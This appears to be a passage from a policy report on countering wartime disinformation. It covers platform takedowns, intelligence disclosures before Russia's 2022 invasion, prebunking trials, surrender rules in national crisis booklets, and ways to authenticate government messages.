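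The Commission has apparently never used this crisis power. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, it used its ordinary powers to demand information from X, some of it within six days, and opened an investigation in December. Two years later it fined X €120 million, its first fine against the company under the act, over blue check marks, advertising records and researchers' access to data. The crisis power might also not apply to a distant war, because the EU itself has to be under threat. Even in a war on the EU's border, the regulators' recommendation and the Commission's decision would probably take days.

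Telegram, one of the main sources of war news in Russia and Ukraine, falls outside the crisis power unless the EU classifies it as a very large platform. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Telegram has said it has fewer. It does restrict some channels in particular countries. In December 2024, for example, the channels of several Russian state outlets became unavailable in some EU states.

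Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, has also argued against removing some wartime channels. In October 2023 he pointed out that Hamas had used Telegram to warn residents of Ashkelon, Israel, to leave before a rocket attack, and asked whether closing its channel would save lives or endanger more. Residents would want to see such a threat even though it serves the attacker.

### The case for and against fast removal

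The case for fast removal depends on how quickly people see a post. If the rate of new views halves every six hours and nobody uploads a copy, removing a false post after one hour prevents about 89 percent of its views, compared with about 12 percent after 18 hours. A label also seems inadequate for some dangerous posts, such as PRISONBREAK's assurance that the area around the bombed prison was safe.

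The first argument against takedowns is that platforms remove posts by mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts the share of mistaken removals at about one in ten across all subjects. War footage is probably harder to judge than most content, because real footage of atrocities looks like the graphic violence that platforms' software is meant to remove. After the Hamas attack, Meta set its software to remove posts more readily, and it took down a video of dead and injured people, including children, outside al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. It then rejected the user's appeal automatically. Meta restored the video only after the Oversight Board took the case, and the Board ruled in December 2023 that the removal had been wrong.

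Removal can also destroy evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based partly on videos from social media that appeared to show executions. In 2020 Human Rights Watch found that 11 percent of the online material its reports had cited since 2007 had disappeared. In 2023 BBC reporters uploaded a Ukrainian journalist's footage of civilians killed near Kyiv. Instagram removed three of the four videos within a minute, and YouTube removed the same three about ten minutes later.

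Platforms could keep sealed copies of what they remove and give investigators access. This would solve much of the evidence problem, but it would not help the public, or a foreign government deciding whether a massacre has taken place.

Governments can abuse the power to order removals. Eight days after invading Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Democracies also go too far. During the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, X said that India had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts there, including those of international news organisations, and had given no evidence or justification for many of them. The EU's ban on RT had a clearer legal basis, and the General Court upheld it in July 2022. But the ban gave other governments a precedent to cite.

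Much of the disagreement comes from treating every post alike. A false claim that a place is safe can get someone killed within the hour, so there is a strong case for removing it at once and correcting any mistakes later. An exaggerated picture of a ruined city rarely does such harm, and labeling it quickly would probably be enough. For many other posts, slowing their spread while someone checks them is a reasonable compromise. But if few people can see a true report of a massacre for its first day, ministers may decide what to do before it reaches them.

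Removing accounts for deceptive behaviour avoids most arguments about whether their posts are true, but it can hurt people who have good reasons to hide their identity. PRISONBREAK's operators used false names and pictures that did not show a face. An Iranian dissident might do the same to stay out of prison. A platform therefore needs stronger evidence, such as shared email domains or payments from one source, before it treats a group of anonymous accounts as a covert network.

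### Texts, broadcasts and app alerts

Several of the wartime operations that reached the most people did not depend on social media. During the June 2025 war, hackers interrupted Iranian state television's satellite signal with footage of protests and calls for an uprising. The broadcaster told viewers to ignore the messages, which it blamed on enemy interference. A broadcaster can also cut a hijacked signal, but this takes its genuine news off the air too.

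Phone apps usually send alerts through services run by Apple and Google, so either company could in principle cut off a hacked app. But it would first have to learn of the hack and be sure the app's owner had not sent the messages. The alerts from the Iranian prayer app BadeSaba lasted only about half an hour, and millions of people may have received them by then.

Mobile operators can block a sender's number or filter texts that contain a certain phrase, but the first batch will usually get through. Some texts never pass through an operator's network. In 2017 the Associated Press reported that Ukrainian soldiers fighting in the east were receiving threatening texts, including one that said their bodies would be found when the snow melted. The senders probably used portable equipment that imitates a mobile phone mast and makes nearby phones connect to it. An army can try to find and destroy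 the transmitter, or order its soldiers to switch off their phones.

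## Preparing before a crisis: published intelligence, prebunking and public guidance

Takedowns and corrections begin after a message has gone out, which is often too late in the first hours of a war. Governments can also prepare people beforehand. The United States and Britain tried this before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 by publishing what they knew of its plans. The disclosures did not stop the invasion, though American warnings probably helped allies respond faster. Prebunking makes people somewhat better at recognising manipulation in tests, but nobody has shown that it changes what they do in a war. Several countries also tell citizens in advance to disbelieve any report of surrender. This advice is sensible only if the government can prove that a real announcement is its own.

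### What Washington and London disclosed

By late October 2021 American officials thought Russia might be preparing to invade Ukraine. President Joe Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to warn Putin of the consequences. *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College study (Jones, 2026), reports that Burns left believing Putin had already decided to attack.

Biden had the intelligence agencies prepare some of their material for release. Officials proposed items that might spoil Russian plans, and the agencies decided what the government could publish without revealing how they had obtained it.

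| Date | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Russia is planning an offensive in early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops (a deliberate leak to The Washington Post) |
| 14 January 2022 | Russia has operatives in place to stage a false-flag attack in eastern Ukraine |
| 20 January | Russian intelligence is recruiting Ukrainian officials for a takeover; Washington names four people |
| 22 January | Britain says Moscow wants to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv |
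| 3 February | Russia plans to film a fake massacre as a pretext |
| 11 February | The invasion could start any day, and Americans should leave Ukraine |
| 18 February | Russian military intelligence was behind that week's attack on Ukrainian banks |

Most of these releases came without proof. The film described on 3 February was supposed to use corpses, actors posing as mourners, and Ukrainian equipment as evidence that Ukraine was killing Russian speakers. When an Associated Press reporter asked the State Department's spokesman for evidence, the spokesman offered only his own statement. Britain said its own analysis agreed, but the public still had to trust a government.

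Outsiders could check the troop movements, because commercial satellites photographed them and Russian soldiers posted about them. Huminski (2023) points out in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* that such sources can show where forces are but not what leaders intend.

The disclosures were also an organised effort to change what people believed, and the officials behind the December leak stayed anonymous. The disclosures differed from Russia's operations mainly in that their central claim was true and the two governments openly stood behind most of them.

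### Deterrence and delay

The disclosures did not deter Russia from invading, but some American officials say they delayed the attack. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, was convinced that they did, and Jones also thinks a delay is likely.

The evidence for a delay is thin. On 10 February American agencies expected the invasion around 16 or 17 February, and it came on the 24th. But they also had signs that Putin's advisers were still working out when the troops would be ready. Putin also had reason to wait until the Beijing Winter Olympics ended on 20 February, since he needed China's goodwill. Jones relies heavily on press interviews with the officials who ran the policy, who would like to think it achieved something.

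Huminski doubts that any amount of disclosure could have stopped Putin. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight, and Putin apparently believed that Russia could withstand sanctions. Putin could see from the published plan that others knew about it, but publishing it did little to change how they would respond.

### Did exposure spoil the pretexts?

No film matching the American description is known to have appeared. Huminski thinks the warnings may have stopped Russia from carrying out some of its planned provocations. But Russia may have dropped the film for other reasons, the film may have been one of several options, or the intelligence may have been wrong.

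Suppose planners normally discard half of the pretexts they prepare. A film would then have a 50 percent chance of never appearing even if exposure had no effect on it, so its absence could at most double the odds that exposure stopped it. To learn more, researchers would need to compare exposed plans with similar unexposed ones, and only the Russian government has a full list of those.

Other staged material did appear. The separatists' film of a supposed attack on a chlorine tank has a file date that suggests its makers finished it after the United States had publicly warned of a staged film. The warning did not end the practice, but it gave journalists and investigators a reason to examine later material closely.

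Huminski adds that discrediting a pretext matters only if the attacker needs one, and only among the people it is meant to persuade. Russian television viewers were unlikely to hear the American warning from a source they trusted.

AI could make this kind of exposure harder. The film that the US government described required bodies, actors and equipment, so a lot of people would have had to know about it and discuss it. One person with a video generator might now make something similar in an afternoon. Intelligence agencies would then have fewer conversations to intercept and less time to warn anyone.

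### Did the warnings unite the allies?

In mid-November 2021, Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors. The British, Canadian and Baltic representatives agreed with her, but French and German officials did not. They wanted more proof than Washington would share and remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. They also thought Russia had too few troops near the border to occupy Ukraine.

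They were wrong about the invasion but partly right about the occupation. American agencies correctly predicted the invasion but overestimated Russia's ability to take Kyiv within days. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the attack began, and German officers had to evacuate him by road.

After about a month of briefings, the allies agreed to plan for an invasion even though they still disagreed about whether it would happen. This is the best evidence that the warnings helped, because the allies agreed before the invasion itself could unite them. But most of those warnings were private, so the agreement is weaker evidence that publishing warnings helps.

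The allied response was faster in 2022 than after Russia took Crimea in 2014. The EU imposed sanctions on whole sectors of the Russian economy within two days of the invasion, compared with more than four months after the annexation. However, a full-scale invasion would probably have brought a quicker response than the nearly bloodless seizure of a peninsula even if Washington had published no intelligence.

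Huminski judges that the disclosures worked less well outside the Western alliance. On 2 March 2022 the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but 35 countries abstained, including China and India. Some had reasons to abstain, such as arms purchases from Russia, that no intelligence release could have changed.

### What disclosure costs

Ukraine bore some of the economic cost of the public warnings. President Zelensky doubted the early warnings, which he found too vague, and feared that repeating them would cause panic and wreck the economy. He later told The Washington Post that a public warning in the autumn would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month. He was defending his own decision, but a government that expects an attack does have to weigh economic losses against better preparation.

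Every release also gives the other side clues about how the information was obtained. Russia could compare a published detail with the list of people who knew it, then look for a spy or change its communications. Jones cites American intercepts in which Russian operatives were disturbed that their plans had come out. This suggests disclosure can cause disruption, but outsiders can't tell how many sources the United States lost. Burns said careless disclosure is the surest way to lose good intelligence, so he expected the practice to continue only as an exception.

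A warning can also damage its author's credibility. After news reports named 16 February as the likely date of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the day passed without one, Russia's foreign ministry mocked the Western press by asking for a schedule of the year's invasions. Russia invaded eight days later, but if it had cancelled the attack, the same warnings would have looked like a false alarm.

*Public intelligence as a strategic tool* compares the Ukrainian case with the 2003 Iraq war and Israel's war against Hamas. It argues that successful disclosure depends on accurate information and on trust built beforehand. In 2003 the United States and Britain published incorrect intelligence to justify their own invasion. Governments have good reason to publish satellite images and other checkable evidence whenever possible, because the public needs a way to tell whether a government is exposing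 another country's pretext for war or offering its own.

### How prebunking works

Prebunking applies the same idea to the public, usually without secret information. It is based on inoculation theory, which compares a weak dose of manipulation to a vaccine. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* lists three parts: a forewarning that someone may try to manipulate people, an example of the manipulation, and a refutation that explains how to recognise and answer it.

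Before an invasion, a government might warn that a fake video of the president surrendering could appear, show a labelled example, and explain where a real announcement would come from. This prepares people for one claim. Other campaigns explain a manipulation technique, such as putting a new caption on old footage, in the hope that people will recognise it in any story. Explaining techniques suits a country that does not know what the attacker will say.

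Prebunking can reach people before a claim does, unlike the fact-checks that Justwan and colleagues tested on the day of the invasion. But people may forget the lesson before they need it.

### Trials of prebunking

In July 2024 Moonshot, a company that works against online harms, ran a campaign across Ukraine with Google and its research unit Jigsaw. Videos narrated by Ukrainian influencers used family conversations and humour to explain emotional manipulation, footage taken out of context, and fake grassroots movements. In surveys on YouTube, viewers' ability to recognise a technique rose by 8.7 percent on average, and by 17.8 percent for the video about fake grassroots movements. Similar campaigns produced rises of 5.4 percent in Germany in 2023 and 1.5 percent across five EU countries in 2024.

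If these figures are percentage points, about 11 or 12 Ukrainians had to watch a video for one more person to answer correctly, compared with about 67 people in the five-country campaign. The Ukrainian result is encouraging because the country was at war, but Moonshot was reporting on its own campaign and did not say how long after the video people answered. Recognising a technique in a survey is also easier than recognising it during a missile strike.

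van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, report a much larger effect from a 19-second Instagram advertisement in Britain. It warned about fearmongering, using the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". In a later poll with two possible answers, 60 percent of people who had watched at least half of it recognised emotional manipulation in a headline, compared with 38 percent of a control group. Five months later the gap was still 22 points.

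That gap probably overstates how much people learned from the advertisement, because the researchers could not assign them to groups entirely at random. They had to target 188,137 people in the control group to get 403 answers, but only 45,285 in the group that had watched the video. The viewers were therefore about four times as likely to answer, which suggests they were more interested in the subject to begin with. This could also explain why the gap did not shrink in five months, although the effect fades in most other studies.

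*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 participants in total, on how the effect of prebunking fades. In one, a text that prepared people for a misleading claim about climate scientists had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations on the same day, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. An online game about manipulation techniques had a similar effect at first, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days. The effect of videos, like that of the text, could last a month.

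How much people remembered predicted how long the protection lasted. Among people who read the climate text again after about a week, the effect at 29 days was 0.48. The difference from reading it once was not statistically significant, but rereading clearly improved memory. A government should therefore repeat its warnings as the danger grows. Washington described the staged film 21 days before the invasion, and someone who heard about it only once might have forgotten much of it by the time the invasion began.

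Getting better at recognizing manipulation may not change what people share. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, aimed advertisements at 967,640 Twitter users, half of whom were meant to see a prebunking video. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or reposted. But because of how Twitter matched the lists of users, only about 7.5 percent of the target group may have seen the video. Even if those viewers had shared 10 percent fewer links to unreliable sites, the group's average would have fallen by less than 1 percent, so the trial could not show whether prebunking changes sharing.

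The researchers also found that they could get statistically significant results in opposite directions by changing the number of hours they analysed. This is a reason to be cautious about any field study that reports one convenient time window.

Soldiers and police officers matter more than most audiences at the start of a war, but there is little research on them. An experiment in the summer of 2023 tested 525 Czech police officers and 93 soldiers. Some saw a meme warning that ordinary-looking news articles might contain Russian disinformation, others saw a patriotic meme, and a control group saw neither. All then rated false or misleading claims about the energy crisis. The warned group accepted the claims about as much as the control group did, scoring 0.271 compared with 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 meant complete acceptance.

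The meme had no detectable effect, but it was a weak form of prebunking because it gave a warning without a refutation. The officers already rejected most of the claims, which left little room for improvement, and they were volunteers rather than a random sample. The result supports testing material on soldiers before relying on it, but does not justify giving up on training them.

| Trial | What researchers measured | Result |
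|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Ukraine | Recognising a technique | 8.7% average gain |
| van der Linden and colleagues, Britain | Recognising emotional manipulation in one headline | 21-point gap, probably inflated |
| Maertens and colleagues, text | Resisting a misleading climate claim | Clear effect, about half gone after eight days |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, Twitter | Posts and reposts | No change found, but few saw the video |
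| Czech police and soldiers | Judging false claims | No effect |

Prebunking could also make people too suspicious. Van der Linden and colleagues cite reviews of earlier experiments that found no undue doubt about credible content, but they concede that a message can be emotional without being misleading. Real news from a bombed city is frightening, and so is a genuine evacuation order, so a campaign that teaches people to distrust frightening messages should also tell them which warnings to obey.

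### Why Russian messages failed inside Ukraine

Ukraine had years of practice countering Russian information warfare before 2022. Between 2015 and 2021 it started several projects to coordinate its response, some with British and other foreign help. In 2017 it blocked VKontakte, and in February 2021 it took three pro-Russian television channels off the air. That spring it opened two government centres to counter disinformation.

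Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, judges that Ukrainians were relatively well prepared when the full invasion began and finds little evidence that Russian messages had much strategic effect in Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers had been receiving personal threats by text since 2014, so the method no longer surprised them. Most of the personal details in such messages were out of date by mid-2022. Ukrainian officials also kept quiet about some successful cyberattacks, which made it harder for Russia to use the damage to frighten people.

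But Russia also made Ukraine's task easier. According to Chatham House, Russian planners saw Ukrainians as frustrated Russians who wanted to be liberated, and wrote messages for people who largely did not exist. During the siege of the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol, Russian leaflets and loudspeakers told the defenders that Kyiv could not control the nationalists in its army, which gave them little reason to surrender.

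Nobody can separate the effect of Ukraine's preparation from the effects of Russia's mistakes and the Ukrainian army's success around Kyiv, which made every message about defeat less believable. Results also varied by region. Collaborators helped Russia take parts of the south with little resistance, and pro-Russian feeling remained strong in some places within range of Russian broadcasts. Other countries that copy Ukraine's programme may not get the same result, especially if their attacker understands them better than Russia understood Ukraine.

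Russia prepared its own public mainly by cutting it off from other views. Chatham House finds that Ukrainian efforts to reach Russians had little success, partly because anyone caught passing on a message risked severe punishment. This control has a weakness in the opening phase of a conflict. Russian state media were slow to adjust when the invasion went wrong and when Wagner mercenaries mutinied in June 2023, because they had no prepared explanation for either.

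### Telling people that any surrender is false

Some countries give their citizens a rule to follow when they can't check a message. In November 2024 Sweden began sending a new edition of its crisis booklet to more than five million households. It states that Sweden will never surrender if attacked and that any suggestion otherwise is false. The idea goes back to Swedish guidance from the Second World War. Chatham House notes that Latvia's booklet also tells people to ignore fake calls to surrender. Ukraine's prewar booklet had a page on spotting disinformation but no such instruction, so the government's warning about a surrender deepfake in March 2022 gave people guidance that the booklet had not.

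Taiwan's civil defence handbook, published in September 2025, includes a similar rule that any claim of the government's surrender during an invasion is false. Taiwanese ministries also try to answer popular rumours within hours, often with a joke. Cofacts, a volunteer project, lets people forward a suspicious message to a chatbot that looks for an existing fact-check. The chatbot is less useful for new claims on the first morning of a war, because nobody will have checked them yet.

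Finland relies more on schools, which teach children to question sources as part of many subjects. Its government published a new preparedness guide online in November 2024 instead of mailing a booklet to every home. This saves money and makes the guide easy to update, but people have to read or save it beforehand in case the internet fails.

Much more has been published describing these programmes than measuring their effects. Finland has repeatedly come first in a European media literacy index, but the index combines measures such as school results, press freedom and trust, and does not test whether Finns can recognise a fake order. No published trial appears to have tested whether the surrender rule changes what people do. A government could run such a trial cheaply by sending the rule to randomly chosen households and later asking them, and households that did not receive it, how they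 would respond to realistic messages.

Even without trial evidence, the rule has clear advantages. It is short and works without the internet. It also does not require anyone to judge whether a video is AI-made, so the quality of a deepfake makes no difference to someone who has already decided to ignore what it says.

Teaching the public to treat every announcement of surrender as false has a drawback, because governments do sometimes stop fighting. Denmark's surrender on the morning of 9 April 1940 was genuine. Danes who had learned this rule would have rejected a true announcement from their own king and prime minister, and some might have died after the decision to stop. A ceasefire creates the same problem, because soldiers who think the order is fake may keep shooting and give the other side a reason to resume the war.

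Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer on an island in the Philippines, is an extreme example. His commander had ordered him never to surrender. After Japan surrendered in 1945, he dismissed leaflets and appeals announcing the end of the war as enemy tricks. He and his companions killed a number of local people over the following years. He gave himself up only in 1974, when his former commander travelled to the island and read him new orders.

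A better rule would tell people to treat any report of a surrender or ceasefire as false until specified channels confirm it. It should distinguish between the two, since a country may accept a ceasefire without surrendering. Soldiers need a stricter rule that depends on their chain of command. A 1952 Danish decree, written with the German occupation in mind, requires troops to fight back immediately if attacked, without waiting for orders. This gives a forger one less way to delay them, but they still need to authenticate any order to stop.

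### Proving that a message is genuine

A government can prove that a message is its own by sending it through several channels that an attacker would struggle to seize at the same time. These might include public radio, phone alerts, a government app, and officials appearing in person.

| Rule for believing a message | Real message confirmed | Fake accepted |
|---|---|---|
| It appears on one chosen channel | 80% | 10% |
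| It appears on both of two channels | 64% | 1% |
| It appears on any two of three channels | 90% | 2.8% |

Requiring confirmation on two channels makes people less likely to believe fake messages but more likely to miss real ones. Adding a third channel solves much of this problem, though the gain would be smaller in practice because a power cut or one stolen password could affect several channels. A radio station and an app that depend on the same data centre should therefore count as one channel.

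Phone alerts are useful because they reach everyone in an area without a list of numbers, but they are not automatically secure. In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder showed they could send fake presidential alerts to nearby phones with commercially available radio equipment. They estimated that four small transmitters could reach most of a 50,000-seat stadium. An attacker would need many more to cover a country, but four could probably cover most barracks, which are smaller than a stadium.

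An authentic channel can also carry a false message. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents of an incoming ballistic missile. It had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one to their phones. Governments could write and approve corrections for the most likely false messages in advance, so that the person on duty would only have to choose one.

Digital signatures, which Content Credentials use for pictures and video, can also help journalists and other governments check that an announcement is authentic. The issuing office has to publish its public key in peacetime. Few citizens would check a signature during an air raid, but a few broadcasters could do it for everyone if they had the software ready. Anyone who stole the secret key could still sign a fake announcement.

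Zelensky's street video on the second night of the invasion offered simpler proof by showing familiar faces in a familiar place. Video generators can now imitate both, so the same clip would be weaker proof today. A live interview with reporters who know him would be harder to fake, especially in person. Commanders can similarly check who they are speaking to by calling back on a known number or asking for an agreed code. Such checks would also have helped the European mayors who spoke to an impostor posing as Vitali Klitschko.

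All of this requires practice. People will not look for a backup radio frequency if they first hear about it during an attack, and they may not trust it even if they do. Through regular tests, people would learn what a real alert looks like and the government would learn which channels fail.

### Offices opened and closed since 2025

The United States has cut much of its capacity to track foreign influence. Congress let the mandate of the State Department's Global Engagement Center expire in December 2024. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the Global Engagement Center's smaller successor, arguing that the office had helped to silence Americans. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Supporters say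 these offices exposed foreign operations and shared warnings that no company could produce alone.

Critics had a legitimate concern about officials influencing what platforms remove. The government could have restricted that influence and kept publishing evidence about foreign networks, because publishing evidence does not require anyone to delete an American's post.

In November 2025 the European Commission presented the European Democracy Shield, a plan that includes a voluntary centre where member states can share expertise, a network of fact-checkers, and a protocol for responding to major information incidents. Better coordination could help before a war, but a protocol helps in the first hours only if someone has the authority to act without first consulting 27 governments. There is no evidence yet of how the plan would perform in an attack.

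The closures in Washington do not prevent the United States from publishing intelligence as it did in 2021–22. The White House and the intelligence agencies ran that campaign, and a president can still declassify what the agencies collect. It is less certain that a president would want to. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week during a political dispute. A country that relies on an ally to expose an attacker's plans therefore also needs its own sources and a public that knows where to look for the government's answer.
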